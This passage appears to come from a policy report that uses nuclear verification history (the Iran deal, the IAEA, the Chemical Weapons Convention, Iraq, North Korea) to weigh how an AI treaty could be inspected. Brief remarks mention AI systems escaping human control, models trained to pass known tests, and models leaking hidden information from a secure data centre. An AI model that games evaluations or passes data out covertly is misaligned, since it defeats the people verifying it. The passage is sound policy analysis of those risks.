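Critics thought 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. According to USIP's *The Final Deal*, American officials replied that the IAEA normally had no deadline for resolving disputes over undeclared sites, and that its swabs could still find traces of uranium after 24 days. The reply is fairly strong for uranium but much weaker for work that leaves no residue, such as modelling a bomb on a computer or training an AI model.

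Access to military sites was also disputed. The agreement did not exempt them, but it barred access requests aimed at interfering with military activities, which gave Iran a basis for objecting. Only the IAEA could request access, as the Israeli institute INSS pointed out, so inspections depended heavily on its director general's willingness to press a case. A government with good intelligence about a site had to persuade the IAEA to act on it, whereas under a reciprocal treaty with challenge inspections it could have demanded the inspection itself.

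A party that thought Iran was breaking the agreement could also threaten to bring back UN sanctions, a process diplomats called "snapback". After up to 35 days of talks, it could notify the Security Council. If the Council did not adopt a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned. Any permanent member could therefore restore them by vetoing that resolution, and neither Russia nor China could use its own veto to protect Iran.

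Snapback is probably the JCPOA's most useful idea for enforcing an agreement through the Security Council, though it was slow. If Iran had refused to open a site and every step had taken its full time, sanctions would have returned 89 days after the IAEA requested access, which is almost as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier example.

### Good reports and an American withdrawal

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA announced that Iran had completed the first steps, and the main sanctions relief began. Inspectors reported over the next two years that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States anyway and reimposed American sanctions.

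His administration argued that Iran had received too much for too little and that the inspections were inadequate (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Supporters rejected both claims. The disagreement was mostly about the terms, and three objections came up repeatedly.

One objection was that the limits expired. The cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and the limit on enrichment and the timetable for access to suspect sites in January 2031. Supporters could answer that Iran's basic safeguards agreement had no end date and that the Additional Protocol would not expire with the JCPOA. However, Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* notes that the protocol gives inspectors weaker powers at undeclared sites than the JCPOA did. An expiry date might be easier to defend for AI. Wasil expects any restriction on advanced AI to be temporary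 and thinks researchers should use that time to learn how to control such systems.

Critics also thought the parties had dealt too quickly with Iran's earlier weapons work. The agreement gave Iran until 15 October 2015 to answer the IAEA's questions and the IAEA until 15 December to deliver its assessment, after which the agency's board would aim to close the matter. The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, with some activities continuing until 2009. The archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 reopened the argument. A full history would have helped inspectors estimate how quickly Iran could build a bomb. Records of past training runs would similarly help AI inspectors judge how close a state was to a forbidden system.

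The third objection was about confidential arrangements between Iran and the IAEA for investigating that history, including at the Parchin military complex. Two members of Congress said IAEA officials had told them of two "side deals", and an interviewer asked Rice about this charge in an exchange reproduced in Grabien's *Flashback — Susan Rice*. John Kirby of the State Department replied on Democracy Now! that the arrangements applied only to the inquiry into past work, and that monitoring of current activity was separate and much stricter. The IAEA routinely keeps states' information confidential, but secrecy made this part of its work harder to defend to people who already distrusted the deal.

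### How inspectors lost their access

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages from mid-2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and most of the JCPOA's extra monitoring, and that year it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. It later removed many of the IAEA's cameras.

Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but they could no longer see how many centrifuges Iran was making. By May 2025 the IAEA had lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's programme, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). Without that record, inspectors may have to count everything again and can't be sure what happened during the gap.

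On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran's parliament then passed a law barring inspectors from its nuclear facilities.

In late August Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure, citing Iran's breaches of the limits. Shortly before, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that the three countries were no longer active participants in the agreement and had no right to use the procedure, and had warned that using it would block the inspectors' return (Iran International, 2025). In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on arrangements for resuming inspections, but Araghchi, by then foreign minister, said they gave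 no immediate access beyond the Bushehr power station (The Algemeiner, *Iran Says More Talks Needed to Bring About IAEA Inspections*, 2025).

UN sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the right to reimpose them was due to expire. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran said it would suspend the new arrangements in response. As its designers intended, Russia and China could not stop snapback. But it punished Iran for breaking the limits without restoring anyone's ability to see what Iran was doing.

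The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). In June, the United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum to halt the war. A clause quoted in DeCamp's *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (2026) provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision.

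Even after a war, the two sides turned to the IAEA again, but within a week they disagreed about what they had signed. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that supervision obviously required inspections and that they would happen soon. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, said that the parties would settle the matter only in a final agreement, once the other side had acted to end sanctions. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) reported both statements in *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*.

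### What inspectors know in late 2026

By mid-November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr, which the strikes had not damaged, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

The biggest gap in the IAEA's knowledge is Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, and says that it cannot establish how much there is now or where it is (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). At 60 per cent, that amount would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities". The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but by November it had gone 17 months without checking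 any of this material.

In a confidential report, the IAEA told its members that it did not know the exact location of Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the 2025 strikes targeted. Iran had declared the plant, but a declaration is of limited use if inspectors cannot visit the site.

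The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran has a legal duty to let them in.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, since others had attacked the facilities, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also cites the danger of further attacks and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). The strikes do not cancel Iran's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But any government that still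 expected bombing would hesitate to show foreigners where its uranium had survived, and inspectors cannot remove that fear.

### How far the IAEA was to blame

The IAEA's measurements of the declared programme seem to have been accurate. It reported compliance while Iran complied and breaches when Iran began to exceed the limits, and governments on both sides of the argument used its figures. There is less evidence about whether it could find secret work, which accurate counts at Natanz could not show. GAO noted in 2016 that the 24-day procedure was untested and that detecting undeclared activity is inherently difficult.

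The United States left the agreement in 2018 even though the agency had good measurements and reported that Iran was complying. The American government believed it could get a better deal through pressure, and reports of compliance had no bearing on that belief. The reports did help the other parties justify staying, and Iran kept within the limits for about another year.

Delegating inspection to the IAEA also got inspectors into Iran when Americans could not have gone, but it did not protect them from the dispute between governments. Iran restricted the agency's inspectors because access was one of the few things it could withhold from its opponents. It did so even though the IAEA had not imposed the American sanctions or bombed the plants. Russia had used New START inspections in much the same way, although those inspectors worked directly for its rival.

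The IAEA has kept more of its verification arrangements than the United States did when New START inspections stopped. Its inspectors still visit Bushehr, its board still meets every quarter to discuss Iran, and Iran's safeguards agreement remains legally binding without the JCPOA. These arrangements would make it easier to resume inspections if the politics improved, but they have not yet been enough to locate the uranium.

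### What this means for an "IAEA for AI"

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025) during the first bombing campaign. He supports an international inspectorate for AI and thinks that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. He says such a body needs access to the largest data centres and a reputation for establishing facts without taking sides. The IAEA largely had comparable access and such a reputation, but they did not prevent the bombing.

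Brundage expects an inspectorate to work best where governments already want the same thing, such as preventing AI systems from escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors can reassure each state that the others are meeting a common minimum standard, but they cannot say what should happen when a powerful state rejects that standard or decides that its rival has become too dangerous.

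A second difficulty is what Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspectorate might likewise track the ten largest data centres and still miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. The JCPOA was designed to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb, which left time for the 89 days of procedure. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, while others could take months, and that nobody yet knows which will matter most.

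Iran is an imperfect test of this argument. When the bombing began, the United States had been out of the agreement for seven years and inspectors had lost much of their access. Brundage accepts that the crisis might not have happened if the JCPOA had still been in force. The case shows that an inspectorate cannot replace an agreement that a major party has abandoned, but it does not show how well an inspectorate could protect an agreement that all the parties still wanted.

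A US–China agreement might resemble the JCPOA if the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports and China accepted limits on training. Washington was able to reimpose sanctions on Iran, but it could not take back chips that Chinese companies had already installed, so it would probably want to release chips in stages, after inspectors had confirmed each Chinese step. Beijing would want some assurance that the next American president would not stop the deliveries while China was still complying. The IAEA could not give Iran a similar assurance in 2018.

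## Setting limits on access: sovereignty, secrecy and national law

Most governments limit who may enter sensitive sites, what they may see and what they may take away. Iran would not admit American inspectors in 2015, and American law bars some nationalities from inspecting sites in the United States. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would meet these limits early, since a single data centre may hold both a company's most valuable property and secret military work.

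### What a state gives up

The most visible drawback of inspection is the presence of foreigners on a state's territory. Under reciprocal inspection, the inspectors are a rival's officials, and some may be intelligence officers. An international inspectorate sends people of many nationalities, and states can usually reject individuals they distrust.

Inspectors also learn secrets. Under reciprocal verification, they report to the rival government, which most wants to know how the inspected country's best models work, although it has to reveal as much about its own. An international inspectorate has no models to improve, but its staff come from dozens of countries, and a hostile intelligence service needs to recruit only one of them to obtain what inspectors have learned.

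Under an international inspectorate, a state may also lose the final say on whether it has complied, which it would keep under a reciprocal treaty. The inspectorate's board can rule against it, as the IAEA's did against Iran. A great power might find that hard to accept, but a small state might prefer it to facing a powerful accuser alone.

Finally, a state faces consequences for leaving an agreement, although the formal requirements are light. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, and New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention about three. A state that leaves a bilateral treaty frees its rival from the limits too, while one that leaves an inspectorate has to justify its decision to all the other members.

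With AI hardware, a state could lose much more by leaving an agreement. If its chips run only with licences issued by the inspecting party, they may be locked after it leaves. If the inspected state issues the licences itself, it can leave and keep using its chips. Harack and colleagues describe a compromise in which several parties each hold part of the key needed to issue licences. But if all of them must agree to each licence, any of them can block it, and anyone who destroys one part of the key can stop all future licences.

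### When openness helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons because inspectors checking compliance would also see things that could help the other side win a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the rarity of such deals, since a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. A workable deal needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

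The lower limit on access comes from the cheater's calculation. In slightly simplified notation, cheating does not pay if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given month, *τ* is the chance that the other side notices a project that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the project's monthly cost. *S* is the benefit the deal creates, which the cheater stands to lose. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if caught and punished. As in the earlier example, *δ* is the monthly chance that the contest continues.

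Suppose *δ* is 0.95, *S* is 40, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each month, inspectors need about a 14 per cent chance of noticing it. If it has a 30 per cent chance, they need about 61 per cent. A state therefore needs to see more of its rival's work if the rival could secretly build something decisive quickly.

The upper limit depends on what inspectors would see besides compliance. The more they see, the more the inspecting side would gain by attacking or racing while the other is exposed. The inspected side could instead shut the inspectors out and start arming. If these two options are together worth more than everything the two states could share in peace, no bargain can satisfy both. When the upper limit falls below the lower one, no level of inspection will work. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was complying, there would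 be no upper limit, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then be possible however tempting the weapon was.

In Iraq in the 1990s, inspections that could uncover weapons work could also endanger Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide such work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

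Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". A government that was behind in AI might refuse inspections for the same reason.

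In the early 1980s, the United States proposed INF inspections at any time and anywhere, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. The treaty the two sides eventually signed allowed much less access.

These cases fit the argument well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and the trade-off does not explain every failure. Russia, for example, admitted New START inspectors for nine years and later refused them for reasons that had little to do with what they might see.

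An inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to report cheating and keep out spies, and spies did get into the UN teams in Iraq. Fear of spying also helps explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement provided close monitoring of Iran's enrichment plants but no regular monitoring of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information useful for bombing. Iran's caution looks more reasonable since the 2025 strikes.

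### Testing the argument on a military data centre

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when the limited item is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian. They are also more dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place. An army might, for example, run 20,000 chips at a secret site, some to analyse satellite images and others to plan operations.

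Inspectors would need to look closely at the computing in a military data centre, because its chips may be identical to those in a commercial one and it could finish a forbidden training run in three months. But a visit would reveal the building's location and power supply, and the data would show what the army was watching and how it planned to fight. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma, in which states want to curb the military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian ones. States would probably not accept inspections of every chip that might have a military use, but exempting all of those chips would leave little to inspect.

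Exempting military sites is the simplest solution, but the exemption could be large enough to defeat the agreement. If a state had a million chips and reserved 5 per cent for its armed forces, inspectors would never see 50,000 of them. That is enough for two of the 20,000-chip training runs in the earlier example at the same time.

Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing military secrets such as stealth aircraft. For chips that an army has to hide, they propose putting a small data centre in a shipping container. Engineers from both sides would check the hardware and seal the container, and the army could then move it anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its computations were lawful, through a network that concealed its position. If the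 signal stopped for too long, the army would have to bring the container in for inspection.

A rival could locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or even a minor earthquake and seeing exactly when the container's sensors registered it. Harack and colleagues call this highly speculative, and shielding and less precise sensors might prevent it. Repairs are also awkward, because replacing a faulty chip could mean taking the whole container back to be checked again.

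The two sides might also agree to train models only at large, known sites and to use the containers only for running finished models. An attack on the known sites would then leave the army's working systems intact, which reduces the temptation to strike first. This assumes that training models, rather than running them, shifts the balance of power and that inspectors can tell the two apart, which reinforcement learning makes harder.

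The pledge by Presidents Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI would also be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to examine the systems that each army least wants the other to understand. The pledge includes no inspections, so neither side has to reveal any secrets.

### Limits that states have already set

States often keep the right to refuse individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject people on the OPCW's list of inspectors before an inspection is announced, and the IAEA needs a state's approval for each inspector. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country. An AI inspectorate would be especially vulnerable to this because few people would have the skills to examine a large cluster. A state could reject the best of them without formally refusing inspections.

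The United States set conditions on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention when the Senate approved the treaty in 1997 and in a law passed the following year. If the owner of a site does not consent to a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant from a judge. For a challenge inspection it needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives an accused state no such right. Samples taken in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory.

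The warrant rules come from the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, so they would apply to an AI agreement whether it used bilateral verification or an international inspectorate. Most American data centres are private property, and a foreign government's suspicion might not persuade a judge to issue a warrant. If Congress extended the ban on exporting samples to AI, American companies could not send their training records to a neutral data centre abroad. Critics warned that other governments would copy the presidential veto, but no challenge inspection has yet tested it.

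The United States also accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which took effect there in 2009, but it excluded activities "with direct national security significance" and any places or information associated with them. It decides for itself what to exclude. The exclusion did little harm to the protocol because everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, the same words might cover any company that trained models for the Pentagon, and China could claim an equally broad exclusion for its own companies.

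American officials went further over biological weapons. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspections, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. The administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it believed the inspections would reveal too little about cheating to justify the other information they would expose.

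AI resembles biology in that defensive and offensive work look alike and companies hold much of the sensitive knowledge. But Harack and colleagues note that the great powers could do without biological inspections partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Governments that expect AI to decide future wars would worry more about cheating, which would give them more reason to accept intrusive checks, but they would also have more secrets to protect.

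### What Washington has ruled out

At a UN debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In a statement to the UN disarmament committee that year, the United States said that it was ready to engage with other countries and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

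The US position has hardened since. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said that AI governance must be local. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington then planned to press the G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN at the time to ask for oversight.

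The American position has commercial as well as constitutional reasons. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links it to the administration's aim of getting other countries to adopt American AI technology and standards. The paper also points to the administration's doubts about large-scale risks from AI. Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

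Taken at face value, these statements rule out an international inspectorate that sets rules for AI or decides whether the United States has broken them. It is less clear whether they rule out delegating inspections to an international body. The United States still relies on the IAEA to inspect Iran, so it does not object to every inspectorate, but it has more to lose from inspections on its own territory.

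Reciprocal inspection seems compatible with the American position, because Washington would negotiate the terms and keep the final say. Four days after Trump's speech, news came that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). This suggests that the administration will deal with Beijing directly on AI, though agreeing to talks is much less than letting Chinese officials into American data centres.

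The larger obstacle is that the administration also opposes the kind of limit inspectors would check. Kratsios told the Security Council in September that there was no justification for pausing the technology's development or restricting it through new global structures, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. As long as that is American policy, changing who inspects will not produce an agreement to limit training.

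The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Even if the United States came to accept limits, the two governments might still disagree about who should inspect, with China preferring a UN body and the United States a bilateral arrangement. China's general openness to oversight is also weak evidence that it would open its own military or leading laboratories to inspection.

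### Managed access

Negotiators have often dealt with secrecy by letting inspectors in but controlling what they see, as New START did with covered warheads. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also admit only one inspector to a room, or limit the team to a few rooms that it picks at random.

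In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it keeps from inspectors has nothing to do with chemical weapons. This stops hosts from using managed access to refuse inspection, but inspectors still lose some certainty. If a host hides forbidden equipment in one of 50 similar rooms and lets inspectors choose ten, the inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it.

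Some of these methods would suit a data centre. A company could cover its cooling designs and customer names while inspectors counted the chips, and could keep them out of rooms that held no AI hardware. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose if inspectors had come to find out what the computers were doing. Inspectors therefore need a way to test a company's code and data without reading them.

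### Confidential computing and the neutral data centre

Confidential computing is the most developed way of doing this. A chip with this feature encrypts data while working on it, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Two parties can inspect a program beforehand, each enter data that the other must not see, and receive only the result. Information barriers serve a similar purpose in warhead inspections.

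The inspected state would enter its model and training records. The inspecting party would enter its tests, which it also has reason to keep secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. Leading AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have the feature. The inspected state could use it to record its work at home and later prove that the work was lawful.

That proof would take place in a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues envisage a building in a country not closely aligned with either side. Nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side would monitor the hardware, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stored data if it feared a raid. A third country or an international institution could run the building, so two states could use one without setting up an inspectorate. Having several centres in different countries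 would stop any one host from threatening closure to extract concessions.

The parties could also do some of their ordinary training in the neutral country. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch, and nobody would have to move the data for testing. States would also have more reason to stay in the agreement, since one that had moved 200,000 of its million chips to the neutral country would risk losing a fifth of its computing power if it left. The two sides could increase the share of chips they keep there in equal steps as trust grew, though a state that feared sudden American or Chinese pressure on the host would probably keep its best chips at home.

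Nobody yet knows how to make such a building secure enough. Confidential computing protects well against casual snooping by the building's owner, but a state with physical access to the chips might still extract data or alter the program. Both sides therefore have to guard and monitor the hardware constantly. They could cut every outside connection, but then their monitoring equipment could not report tampering.

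The chips are another weak point, because China would have reason to distrust Nvidia's and the United States would have reason to distrust Huawei's. Engineers may be able to examine the complete structure of a finished advanced chip, but doing so would destroy it, so they could check only a sample, not the chips in use. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers have yet to build even small computing clusters that both sides can secure.

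Many AI systems now search the internet or use other outside software while they work, so a model could send or receive hidden information even from inside a perfectly secure centre. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot by itself verify such computations. They believe that either building a neutral data centre or finding that it cannot be built would be a turning point for AI verification.

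### Yes or no from a human assessor

Automated tests will sometimes give unclear results, and an inspecting party may not trust software to notice something unexpected. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could then send human assessors into the neutral data centre. The assessors would examine only the material the inspected state agreed to show them, and would answer each question with only a yes or a no.

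This tightly limits leaks through the official channel. A thousand answers would contain at most 1,000 bits, whereas a large model can take up 8 trillion bits (one terabyte). Harack and colleagues suggest that the assessors could signal with flags visible from outside the building. The choice of question still matters, since a single bit could reveal whether a military model had been trained to attack a particular air-defence system.

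Operators can wipe a computer after a test, but an assessor who has seen a clever training method will remember it. The parties could ban assessors from working for AI companies or governments for some years afterwards. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations but possible as a last resort to save an important agreement.

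As milder precedents, Microsoft lets governments examine its source code in controlled rooms, and Huawei has given British officials similar access. But both companies wanted to sell to those governments and could decide that the sales were worth the risk. A state accused of breaking a treaty has no such incentive. And if the assessors report only that the state broke the treaty, without giving details, the accuser has very little to show anyone else.

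## Using national intelligence as evidence

An assessor in a neutral data centre sees only what the inspected state has brought there, and an inspector at a declared site sees only that site. If a state has put 20,000 chips in a building that it left off its declaration, both could do their jobs perfectly and still miss them. Inspectors need to know where else to look, and intelligence services have often told them.

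Under a reciprocal treaty, each government privately checks the other's declaration against evidence from its own satellites and spies, then decides whether to complain. An inspectorate has no spies, so governments pass it tips and it has to decide whether to believe them. Baker points out that the negotiators of the IAEA's original safeguards assumed that national intelligence agencies would reliably find and report secret plants, which they failed to do in Iraq before 1991.

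### Treaty rules that protect satellites

Diplomats call a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts its "national technical means". In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and long-range missiles in the SALT I agreement. Neither agreement provided for inspectors on the other side's territory, so each country had to check compliance remotely. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) forbids each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them.

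SALT I has the same two rules, and both agreements make the same exception to the ban on concealment. Under the SALT I text reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), neither side has to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so, but putting up a new roof to hide them would break the agreement.

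The INF Treaty added a duty to assist satellite monitoring. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask for a satellite view of a base for the permitted SS-25 missile. Soviet crews then had six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles into the open.

Satellites could expose a large violation without any inspectors. In 1983 the United States spotted a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the Soviet border. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the border. Five years later, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, American delegates still had instructions to get that radar and another at Gomel dismantled. Moscow admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. The long dispute did little harm because a radar takes years to build and cannot be moved.

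*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 33 treaties in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research centre at Uppsala University. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) finds similar language in a treaty outside the database, the ban on nuclear tests, which is open to every country. The paper borrows the ABM clause for its own draft agreement, under which the United States and China would each keep an independent verification effort.

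The rules began with two countries because hardly any others had satellites to protect in 1972. A clause written now would also have to cover commercial satellites, which are not "national" means.

### North Korea: pictures that matched the samples

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process, and the two did not match. The analysis pointed to several rounds of separation, some undeclared plutonium and some undeclared waste. So the agency was already looking for hidden waste when it received information about two possible sites. Hans Blix, its director general, told the Security Council in a briefing that the information came from a "third party" (IAEA, 1993).

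In September 1992, two IAEA officials visited a building at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre. They saw a single storey containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second site being buried under earth, its road removed and trees planted on top. Its layout closely resembled a waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which the IAEA knew well. Plutonium is easy to hide, but Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, explained that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

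In February 1993 the IAEA's staff showed the satellite images and the sample results to the Board of Governors in a closed session. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with people who worked on these cases, describes this as the first such presentation in the IAEA's history. Intelligence agencies still controlled the images. The board backed the request for a special inspection without a vote, but North Korea refused it. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance.

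In a statement that the IAEA circulated, North Korea accused the United States of masterminding the affair. The accusation would have carried more weight if the pictures had been the only evidence. But the IAEA had taken the samples itself, with North Korea's permission, and they showed that something was missing before anyone suggested where it might be.

### Iraq: spies among the inspectors, then bad tips

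After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Governments lent it experts and intelligence, and an American U-2 spy plane flew over Iraq on its behalf. American agencies also used the inspections to gather intelligence for themselves. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that they had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge.

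By then the inspections had collapsed. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the targets were units that protected Saddam Hussein. The spying made Iraq's complaints partly true and damaged an inspectorate that many other countries relied on, though it does not explain all of Iraq's obstruction.

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence but refused to supply any in return. That protected the inspectors' independence, although it gave intelligence agencies less reason to share.

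When inspectors returned in November 2002, they could test claims that the United States and Britain were using to argue for war.

| Claim | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger | The documents were forgeries, and one letter bore the name of a minister who had left office about a decade earlier |
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges | The tubes fitted an existing Iraqi programme to build artillery rockets |
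| Lorries in satellite pictures showed Iraq clearing chemical weapons from a site | The movements could have been routine |
| Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories | Inspectors found no evidence of them |

UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months. Blix said afterwards that inspectors had found anything at only three of the sites intelligence services had suggested, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction. The IAEA reported on 7 March 2003 that the Niger documents were forged, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. American-led searchers then concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

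The story of the mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing it. German intelligence passed on his account and American officials repeated it. An inspectorate that hears the same claim from two governments may therefore have only one witness, and it cannot tell whether that is the case if neither government will name its source.

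### The Iranian archive

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's records of its past nuclear weapons work. Israel showed some of the documents to journalists and gave material to the IAEA. Iran called the archive a fabrication. Israel was hostile to Iran and wanted the nuclear agreement to fail, so the IAEA had good reason to be careful with the material.

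That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly named another warehouse, at Turquzabad. Iran had removed the containers it kept there by the time inspectors took swabs in early 2019, but laboratories still found particles of processed uranium. The archive pointed to more places, and in January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two of them. Iran refused for about seven months. Inspectors later found uranium particles at both.

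Iran never gave an explanation that the IAEA considered credible. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran non-compliant, mainly because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared sites. Israel, which had supplied the tips, began bombing Iran the next morning. Inspectors had tested the information properly, but any government that opens a suspect site in future may worry about how else the country that supplied the tip will use the findings.

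### Testing a tip without seeing its source

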